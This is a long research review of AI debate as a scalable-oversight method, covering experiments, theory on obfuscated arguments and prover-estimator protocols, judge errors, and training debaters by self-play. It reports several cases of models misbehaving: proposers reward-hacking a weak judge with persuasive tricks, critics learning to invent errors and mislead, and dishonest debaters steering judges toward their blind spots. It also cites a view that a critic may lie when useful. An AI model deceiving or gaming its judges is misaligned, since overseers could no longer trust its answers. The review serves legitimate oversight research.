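When neither debater is defending a correct solution, there is no honest side to blame for poor advocacy. Each debater could still make the true and useful point that the other's solution is faulty, but the format gave them little reason to do so. The researchers later dropped debates between two proposers because debaters judged only on their own answers had no incentive to engage with each other.

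Experiments that assign one correct and one wrong answer can't reveal this failure, and experiments that select for disagreement can reveal only part of it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative search for the truth, but it uses only questions on which two experts initially disagree, which excludes every case in which both experts make the same mistake.

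The 11% figure may exaggerate the problem, because the coding benchmark had faults. One task required a series of dates that included both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten and the judge approved them, so the programs failed the test and the judge's approval counted as an error. In their May paper, Elasky and colleagues reported quality problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 original tasks and blamed such faults for the high rate of wrong approvals in February. Some debates in which "both sides were wrong" may therefore have had two honest sides and a correct verdict.

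Faulty tests can't explain all of the February results, because debate also did poorly on some ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solution must match an exact grid. With GPT-5-mini as proposer and critic, the judge was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. The researchers then applied best-of-4 selection to the speeches, leaving the solutions unchanged. Accuracy rose to 80.1% in debate and fell to 75.0% in consultancy. Better debate speeches prevented some wrong verdicts, mostly by making the judge less likely to approve a faulty solution. On the coding problems, where most solutions were already correct, the same selection helped consultancy about two points more than debate.

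## Losses that theory predicts even for a competent honest debater

The honest debaters in these experiments, both people and models, sometimes made mistakes. Theorists can instead assume an honest debater that never makes mistakes and work out when it would still lose.

### Debate between perfect players

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that for every problem in a very large class called PSPACE, there is a weak judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. The judge is weak in that its running time has the same kind of limit.

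The proof treats debate as a game. The answer is "yes" exactly when the debater arguing for "yes" can open the debate and respond to every possible reply in a way that leads the judge to decide for "yes". The honest debater therefore always has a winning strategy, and the theorem assumes that the debater finds it.

"AI Safety via Debate" conjectures that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but this doesn't follow from the paper's theorem. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it can't show which task takes more effort.

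One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how much the outcome depends on perfect play. In a small version, a proposer says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The proposer must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to seven, so at least one is false. The critic picks a half to dispute, the proposer splits that half again, and they repeat this until a single number is left, which the judge tests.

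| Range in dispute | Proposer's counts for the halves | True counts | Half the critic must pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and the critic wins. But if the critic picks 0–7 at the start, the proposer can tell the truth from then on, and the judge ends up confirming a true claim. The critic then loses a debate it was certain to win because of one wrong choice. The honest debater in *The Cool War* could recover from a bad opening because that format let debaters return to earlier points, whereas in this format changing the line of argument counts as conceding.

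Small error rates add up quickly over a debate. A critic who has an independent 95% chance of making each choice correctly wins 81% of debates with four choices. A debate about the number of primes below about a billion takes 30 choices, and the same critic would win only 21% of the time.

Irving and colleagues knew that no practical system plays optimally. They hoped that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead the judge, and called this hope "far from a solid argument". They also assumed that debaters are about equally strong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggests that a stronger debater will often win from the worse position, as in Go, and that a losing debater may complicate the debate to improve its chances.

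The critic in the prime-counting game has to count the primes in each half to be sure of choosing correctly. For very large ranges this is far beyond any computer, so a critic with realistic limits has to guess.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The dishonest debaters found a series of tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The researchers changed the rules to stop each trick, but they had no fix for obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

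A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument without understanding where it fails. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must be substantial enough to help the case and must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends that claim the same way and keeps repeating the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

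A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can prove that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably telling which one at every further split would amount to factoring the number.

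Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong. An honest debater with no idea where the error is has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the faulty step. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't improve those odds, because the debater must guess which half contains the error ten times in a row. A debater who chooses the correct half 70% of the time reaches the error in only 2.8% of debates. To reach it in half of debates, the debater must be right about 93% of the time at each split.

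The judge can't solve the problem by checking a few steps. If the judge starts at 50% on whether the argument is sound, finding no errors in 20 random steps raises the probability only to 50.5%. If the judge instead rejected every long argument in which nobody can point to an error, a dishonest critic could defeat sound arguments by claiming that they must have a mistake somewhere. Checking works much better when an argument fails only if many of its steps are wrong. If 100 of the 1,024 steps were wrong, 20 random checks would find at least one error about 87% of the time.

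An honest debater who loses to such an argument has not made a mistake, because it had no better option. The loss comes from a limit of ability that the opponent shares, since it can't find the error either. Training both debaters may not remove this limit, because as the honest debater learns to search longer arguments, the opponent can learn to write them. The loss also depends on the opponent's skill at dishonesty, because a less skilled opponent would have made a claim that the honest debater could refute instead of choosing an argument that nobody can check.

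In the RSA case, however, the honest debater might persuade the judge that an error in the proof of a primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find an error would then count in the proof's favour. A debater who could have made this point but didn't has made an ordinary mistake. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano didn't expect their RSA example to defeat debate, but they could build arguments without this weakness for all the physics questions they were studying.

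Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their data, but their debates were poorly suited to producing them. The answers depended on a story that both debaters had read, so a false claim about it could usually be answered with a quotation, and the 750-character limit left little room for a long chain of reasoning. Their result is reassuring about debates on reading comprehension, but it is little evidence about debates on physics or large computer programs.

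### Protocols that limit the honest side's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as *T* log *T* in the simplest version. The number of human judgements does not depend on *T*.

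The proposer has to write out the whole chain of reasoning, and the critic can stop the proposer at any step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of this debate for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. At each step, the proposer states the probability that the next entry in the chain is a 1 rather than a 0. Both debaters contribute to a random number that determines the entry, so neither can rig it. If the critic disputes a stated probability, the judge estimates it from repeated samples and decides the debate on that step alone. If the critic never objects, the final entry is the answer.

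This removes the search problem in the 1,024-step example, because the critic can check every step in turn. The loss is no longer unavoidable, but the critic can still lose by mistake, either by skimming past the error or by objecting to a sound step. If the error is halfway through and the critic wrongly objects to one sound step in a thousand, the critic reaches the error only about 60% of the time.

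The protocol needs a complete argument that a careful human could check, and many correct answers may not have one of manageable length. Barnes and Christiano had already pointed out that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that shows a layperson why. The version for variable judgements also assumes that if every probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K*ε, for some fixed *K*. The number of samples required is constant but can be large. With *K* = 1, the formula that Holland and colleagues give requires 20 to 30 million samples of the disputed step, though proofs of this kind aren't designed to keep the number low.

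*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that avoids writing everything out. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each without having to say which is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge. The prover gains from an error in the estimates only if it correctly names the error's direction.

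Suppose a dishonest prover offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. The estimator gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true, and the judge can check a subclaim directly. If the prover picks one at random and argues that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time. The average gain is zero, so hiding the error does not help the prover. If all four subclaims were true and the prover knew it, the same move would gain 0.25 every time.

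This works for an honest prover only under two conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subquestion that comes up, and the argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If two-thirds of a set of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. An argument that needs all of its 1,024 steps has ρ = 1,024, so an estimator can reject the conclusion while barely doubting any single step. (A 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability, after its authors found an error in the original main theorem.)

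An honest estimator can beat a false argument on average even when the argument is unstable. But an honest prover whose only argument for a true claim is too unstable will lose even if it makes no mistakes. The designers chose this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. The unavoidable loss now falls on the defender of a true answer instead of the critic of a false one, which is safer but makes the system less useful. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments had about 30 claims when less than half written out, and the judge often needed 99% confidence in a single claim to favour the honest side.

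The estimator's workload is also a concern, because the theorem's bound on it includes the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about 16,000 for four subclaims and 11 billion for ten.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) allows more delicate arguments but requires more computation. Its guaranteed chance of catching a wrong answer is ρ^(−*d*), where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is and *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that chance is 1 in 1,024, the same as guessing a step at random in the earlier example. Catching the error reliably would require many such debates.

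### Judges who err in predictable places

These guarantees also assume that the judge correctly answers the small questions at the end of a debate. Irving and colleagues ran an experiment with a judge that had consistent weaknesses, a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. They chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so they played almost perfectly.

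The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Letting the liar win on any wrong guess therefore lowered the honest debater's win rate by 14.5 and 25.5 percentage points, without any change in the debaters' skill.

The remaining losses were concentrated on particular digits. Liars could easily convince the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The researchers suspect this was due to another rule, which let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. Without that rule, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing black pixels where an 8 would have a white stroke.

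*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* is a later version of this experiment that adds consultancy. As the AI debaters became more capable against a fixed judge, the judge's accuracy fell in consultancy but stayed level in debate. But debate was barely better than combining the judge's guesses over many random sets of pixels. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by making the judge harder to exploit, rather than through the step-by-step narrowing that the 2018 theorem describes.

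*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models a human judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. A low ε offers little protection by itself, because debaters influence which questions the judge has to answer. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. If a dishonest debater can steer 40% of debates towards those questions, the judge will get those debates wrong even if the honest debater plays perfectly.

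The proposed defence lets the critic overrule the judge on a limited fraction ε of questions, as if the judge had been wrong there. The side defending a claim can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors. A commenter objected that a critic could use the whole allowance on the few questions that matter to the claim under debate, and so defeat true claims as well. The proposal's author concedes that ε is difficult to measure without known answers, and suggests raising it until the system stops being useful and then lowering it a little.

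According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) warns that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk. A jury whose members share a bias would not reduce it, because a majority vote preserves the error.

Carro and colleagues tested this with AI juries that discussed each debate before deciding. In seven-member juries drawn from five different models and given varied backgrounds, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In juries of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. But the debaters defended fixed statements and did not search for the jury's weaknesses, so a varied jury might do worse against opponents trained to find them.

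### Sorting losses by what would reverse them

Researchers could tell avoidable losses from unavoidable ones by replaying each debate many times with the same judge, rules and opponent while varying the honest debater's approach. If another approach wins much more often than the original, the loss was avoidable. Many of the losses that Khan and colleagues examined were probably avoidable, because the story often contained a decisive line that the debater hadn't quoted.

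If new attempts don't help, the researchers could tell the honest debater exactly where the opponent's argument goes wrong. If the debater then wins, it had lost because it couldn't find the flaw, and the remedy is a protocol that requires less searching. If it still loses, they could relax the rules on evidence, as with the black pixels. If that fails too, they need a different judge. When a true claim has only a delicate argument behind it, the researchers would also have to test whether it wins under a protocol that accepts such arguments, because its defender may lose prover-estimator debate despite knowing everything relevant.

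Replays are better at showing that a loss was avoidable than that it was unavoidable, because the debater might have found a winning argument with more attempts. Existing transcripts can still give a rough idea of which losses were avoidable. Nearly all the losses on logic problems that Kenton and colleagues reviewed came from the judge's faulty logic, so those cases need a better judge. In one of the 12 losses on common misconceptions, the judge could not have decided the question without access to an outside source. Six others involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its answer. An honest debater who challenged that interpretation might have won some of them, but clearer questions would have been the surest fix.

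## Training debaters to make fewer losing mistakes

Replaying a lost debate can show that the honest debater had a better argument available. Training aims to make the debater find such arguments in future debates. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. In debate training, the score usually comes from the judge, so nobody has to label the mistakes or know the correct answers.

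### Which mistakes a reward for winning can correct

Suppose a model repeatedly defends the claim that Halloran stayed behind because the ship was unsafe. In some debates it quotes the inspection log, and in others it quotes only a description of Halloran's uneasy look. If the judge finds the log more convincing, training makes the model more likely to search for similar passages, including in other stories. Training can also correct habits such as ignoring objections or repeating quotations, because they lower the reward.

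Overclaiming and misreading are harder to correct because the judge can't see the story. If the debater writes that Halloran never had money troubles and the opponent doesn't object, the false claim may earn a higher reward, and training will then encourage more claims like it. An honest debater learns accuracy only if its opponents regularly catch its errors.

In self-play, one model argues both sides, so the debater's opponent improves along with it. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. As the model gets better at spotting false claims, its own false claims become riskier. But arguing both sides also trains the model to defend wrong answers.

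A simpler method is best-of-*N* selection, which keeps the most convincing of several drafts. If the debater quotes the log in one draft out of ten, at least one of 16 drafts will quote it 81% of the time. If it quotes the log in one draft out of a hundred, that falls to 15%. Selection alone improves the speech without changing the model. Training the model to produce drafts like the selected ones makes the improvement last, but it can't reinforce an argument that the debater never drafts.

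### Finding the speech that lost the debate

The simplest reward comes at the end of a debate and applies to every speech in it. In the debate about Evelyn Kane, the honest debater quoted good evidence that she had fooled Perat but also lied about who shot her father, and the judge ended with a 1% probability on the correct answer. A single final reward would have discouraged the good quotations along with the lie. Over many debates, training would learn to favor good quotations over lies because good quotations appear more often in wins, but this takes a lot of data. If debaters win 60% of debates with one quotation and 50% with another, a researcher needs nearly 400 debates with each to detect the difference reliably.

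Rewarding a debater for how far the judge moved in each round gives faster feedback but can credit the wrong speech. In Evelyn's debate, the base-2 logarithm of the judge's probability on the correct answer changed by −0.51, +1.10, −1.18 and −5.04 over the four rounds. The honest debater first told the lie in the second round, which scored positive because the opponent had not yet exposed the lie.

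Michael and colleagues suggested training a model to predict a debate's outcome from any point, and using its predictions to reward each turn. A good predictor would lower the score as soon as the debater made a claim that the opponent was likely to disprove. Another solution is to branch the debate. The trainer keeps the earlier speeches fixed, samples several versions of the next one, and continues each version to a verdict. Because the versions share the same history, differences in their average results show which speech was better.

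### Self-play in 2023 and 2024

In a 2023 update, Anthropic described an early self-play experiment in which copies of Claude 2 debated questions from QuALITY, the collection that Michael and colleagues had used. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, so neither could practise replying. Each debater's reward was the judge's log-odds for its answer. If the judge gave an answer an 80% probability, its defender received about 1.39 and the opponent about −1.39. The judge was trained in parallel on the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

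On 500 other questions, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. Most of this gain probably came from training the judge, because both figures average over the same range of weaker and stronger debaters. Accuracy depended heavily on the gap in skill between the honest and dishonest debaters, though less so with the trained judge. When both sides were equally strong, accuracy did not clearly rise with their skill. A researcher who read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them thought training had improved the choice of evidence, although the debaters did not quote more.

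In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a debater while keeping the judge fixed. Each side had two turns. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had first learned to imitate existing debates. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. At each turn, the debater being trained wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Each version's reward, *r*, was the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, averaged over the branches that followed.

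Arnesen and colleagues then trained the model to prefer one version over the other with this probability:

target preference for version A = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

The target is 94% if version A leads to 40 percentage points more confidence than version B, and 67% if the difference is 10 points. Ordinary preference training records only which version is better, so it would treat a decisive quotation and a slight improvement in wording the same way.

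The trained debater beat the version trained only to imitate transcripts in 82.5% of their debates. When copies of the trained debater argued both sides, the judge was four percentage points more accurate than with copies of the earlier version. The judge had not changed, and the debaters' reward did not depend on the correct answers, so this improvement came from the arguments. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent quoted less after training, and the judge became no more accurate.

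Training therefore seems to have led debaters to omit less evidence, but Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that it improved their replies. Judges were right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when they read two consultants who had not seen each other's cases. They were also as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates. Either the small model could not refute its opponent well, or the judges did not use the refutations.

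### Training a proposer against a critic

The debaters in those experiments defended answers that researchers had assigned. In the mathematics experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, the model also learned to produce the answers. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answer was correct. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of such problems. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

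The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. To assign credit to individual turns, they picked one at random, kept everything before it fixed and compared several versions of it.

For a baseline, they trained the proposer alone against the same judge. They also ran a version in which the correct answers determined the reward, as a rough ceiling on what training could achieve. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model earns higher rewards without doing the task better. Their measure of the judge's reliability was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

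MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

The judge approves *TP* correct and *FP* faulty solutions, and rejects *TN* faulty and *FN* correct ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the 30 faulty ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If the proposer then learns to sound convincing, the judge might approve 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the faulty ones. The share approved rises from 75% to 96%, while the MCC falls to 0.20.

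When the proposer trained alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It learned persuasive tricks that had nothing to do with mathematics, and one appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held roughly steady. Training on the correct answers set a ceiling of 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain. On tasks without known answers, nobody can see when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy later falls is hard to use safely.

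Some of that stability, and some of the higher peak, may come from slower training. For debate, the researchers used a quarter of the baseline learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how quickly a proposer trained alone at the lower rate would start to exploit the judge. The estimated 99.87% probability that debate truly had the higher peak is also too high, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

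### What the critic learned

The critic is the honest side when the solution is faulty. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. This should have led it to let fewer flaws pass, but it also stopped conceding when the solution was correct. Its reward was the share of verdicts against the proposer, so it lost as much reward by accepting a correct solution as by missing a real flaw. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but both groups learned the same adversarial behaviour.

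The late critics mostly either pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, or quibbled about the wording of the problem. The judge found the first kind of objection convincing. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

The researchers matched proposers and critics from different stages of training to see whether they were still improving. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40%. The researchers don't know why accuracy levelled off below the ceiling. Their separate experiment with known answers suggested that the critic had trouble getting the judge to accept true objections, which may be part of the explanation.

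In their commentary on the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they would use only the proposer's first solution after training and discard everything the critic says. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic may even lie if that improves the proposer's solutions. They were still disappointed by how much their critics relied on emphasis and exaggeration.

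In the early runs without a word limit, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think the critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. If the critic wins every time, correct and faulty solutions earn the same reward, so the proposer has nothing to learn from.

The rebuttals raised the proposer's accuracy with the weakened judge nearly to the level reached with the ordinary judge. However, the weakened judge still became less reliable over time, about as fast as the ordinary judge had without a rebuttal.

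In a further test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer became about as accurate as it did with normal instructions. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead. The critic learned to invent errors, and the judge often believed them, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same. The critic's honesty therefore affected the proposer's accuracy less than one might expect. However, a model that followed a bad instruction is easier to retrain than one that had learned to deceive.

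### Better answers from a judge that is often wrong

Another team saw a sharper split between the proposer's progress and the judge's. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B working on problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer became more accurate during training and did better than a proposer trained alone. In the version with a rebuttal, however, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and it always spoke last. A stronger judge's verdicts took longer to worsen but showed the same trend.

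A proposer can still learn from such a judge as long as correct solutions win more often than faulty ones. If correct solutions win 20% of the time and faulty ones 5%, solving the problem still improves the proposer's chance of winning, even though most verdicts on correct solutions are wrong. If both win 5% of the time, solving it gives no advantage. The critic's dishonesty, the judge's weakness and the order of turns contributed more to these losses than the honest side's mistakes, because a proposer with a correct solution could answer the first attack but not the last one.

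The results for the proposer are encouraging but preliminary, because the plotted runs used only one random seed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve and the judge could already check. They think this is why that team weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. Carro and colleagues, who summarised both experiments in October 2026, say that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is an open challenge.

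### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues tried using a fixed critic instead of training one alongside the proposer. In preliminary runs, this did no better than training the proposer alone, so they concluded that training both was essential. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* reports a different result. Its experiments used a fixed set of problems, with 50 generated solutions to each, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This allowed stronger selection on one side while the other stayed unchanged, without training any model.

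If a judge ranks *N* solutions from worst to best, the chance that the best of *n* random draws is the solution with rank *k* is

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

Drawing ten times from 50 solutions, rather than once, raises the chance of selecting the top one from 2% to 18%. On coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge preferred lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Also selecting the most damaging critiques produced no further measurable gain.

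Both results may be right, because selection only reweights solutions the model already produces. Over thousands of training updates, the model could learn arguments it would almost never have drafted at the start, including ones a fixed critic regularly misses. The selection experiment also used only 28 problems, so it could have missed a small benefit from better critiques. Its researchers suggest that training the critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to beat an untrained critic. If so, a developer could begin with a fixed critic and start training it if the proposer's win rate rises without a matching rise in accuracy on problems with known answers.

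### Whether to train both sides, the honest side or the judge

Training both sides equally doesn't require knowing which side is honest. It also keeps the gap in skill small, which mattered a lot in Anthropic's experiment. But equal practice doesn't guarantee equal skill. The critic in the mathematics experiments had the advantage of moving second, and dishonest debaters may gain more from practice because earlier training discouraged them from lying. When one model plays both roles, learning one may also interfere with learning the other. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory.

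Extra practice for the honest debater targets its mistakes more directly. On questions with known answers, a trainer could give the honest side more debates or let it choose from more drafts. This would help measure how many wrong verdicts better honest play could prevent. It is a weaker plan for real use, where nobody knows which answer is correct. A model that learns to find better quotations for correct answers will probably also find better ones for wrong answers. If it instead learns to argue well only for the truth, judges and honest debaters will have little experience of strong opposition when a more deceptive model arrives.

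Training the judge makes sense when the honest side already presents enough evidence. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. Training it to predict the correct answer improved its accuracy, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning lowered it. Showing GPT-4 Turbo a few example debates with their correct answers raised its accuracy by about six percentage points, and taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts raised it by four. Majority voting helps less when the judge's errors are systematic. Carro and colleagues found that no method of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy.

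A trained judge may also learn to answer without using the debate. Anthropic's judge got about 67% of the questions right without seeing any arguments, compared with 50% for guessing. If the judge ignores the arguments, the rewards it gives debaters will do little to improve their arguments. Michael and colleagues recommend checking an AI judge against human verdicts as the debaters improve and as debates move to new subjects. Improving the judge also narrows the critic's advantage over it, and Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the critic has such an advantage.

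Whether to train the judge or the debaters depends on which is failing. If a stronger judge reads the same transcripts and gets them right, the judge needs training. If it also gets them wrong, better evidence or criticism is more likely to help. For debates about stories, the missing quotations in earlier experiments are a reason to train the debaters. In the mathematics experiments, training the critic harder without a better judge would probably have led the critic to exploit the judge more.

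### When one side is too weak

Michael and colleagues warn against artificially weakening dishonest debaters, for example by using only models already trained to be helpful and honest. Such debaters might never find the strongest deceptive strategies, so their opponents would never learn to counter them. Accuracy would look high until a more capable model discovered those strategies. This is a serious concern because most debate experiments have used debaters already trained to be helpful and honest.

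A weak honest debater distorts the result in the other direction. If it misses a decisive quotation and the judge reaches the wrong verdict, debate looks less reliable than it would with a competent advocate. Both distortions can occur in the same experiment, and the measured accuracy alone can't show which is larger.

Overestimating debate may lead developers to trust a system that is deceiving its judge, which is worse than neglecting a useful method because they underestimated it. Tests meant to show that debate is safe should therefore give the dishonest side at least as much training as the honest side, and preferably more. An experimenter could hold the honest debater fixed, train its opponent until the judge's accuracy stops falling, and then train the honest debater to respond. If accuracy recovers, a counterstrategy was available but the honest debater had not learned it. If accuracy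 stays low, the cause might be the judge, the protocol or an honest debater that is still too weak.

### Rules that need no training

Later experiments have unevenly tested the extra rounds that Michael and colleagues proposed in 2023 and their advice to let judges question the debaters.

| Remedy | Has anyone tested it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of rounds | Only indirectly, by comparing fixed numbers of rounds | No consistent gain with AI judges |
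| Extra round after the judge changes sides | No published test found | Unknown |
| Questions from the judge | Yes, with AI debaters | No gain for human judges and lower accuracy for AI judges |

In the 2023 study, six of the wrong verdicts came after a single round. If a second round had corrected all six without changing any correct verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 88%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a second round also gives the dishonest debater another chance to persuade a judge who was right.

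Khan and colleagues required three rounds, partly to stop judges from ending debates too early, but did not compare this with letting judges choose when to stop. When they varied the number of rounds, AI judges were most accurate after one or two. Arnesen and colleagues likewise saw no benefit from a second turn. In the best-of-N experiment, adding a rebuttal made the selected solutions more accurate on coding problems and grid puzzles but less accurate on formal mathematical proofs. None of these tests covers the case the rule was meant for, in which an impatient human judge stops before the honest debater can reply. Michael and colleagues also suggested rewarding judges more for being correct, which might reduce early stopping without forcing extra rounds on judges who don't need them.

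The rule about changes of mind would apply to fewer debates. Only two of the 24 wrong verdicts came immediately after the judge had switched sides, so correcting both would have raised accuracy to 86%. A new experiment would need thousands of debates to detect such a small difference in overall accuracy. It would take less work to study only debates in which the judge switches sides, randomly ending half of them and continuing the rest for one more round. The rule takes little work to apply, but until someone runs this experiment, the only support for it is two debates and the reasonable idea that the other side should have a chance to answer.

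Judge questions have been tested most directly. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could comment between rounds or only read the finished debate. With AI judges, adding questions from GPT-4 Turbo lowered accuracy. The human result surprised the researchers because questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever seems most uncertain. One possible reason is that a question can't help much if the honest debater still fails to find the right passage. In the debate about *The Cool War*, the human debater found the right passage after the judge asked how the framing had worked, so questions may become more useful as AI debaters get better at searching the text.
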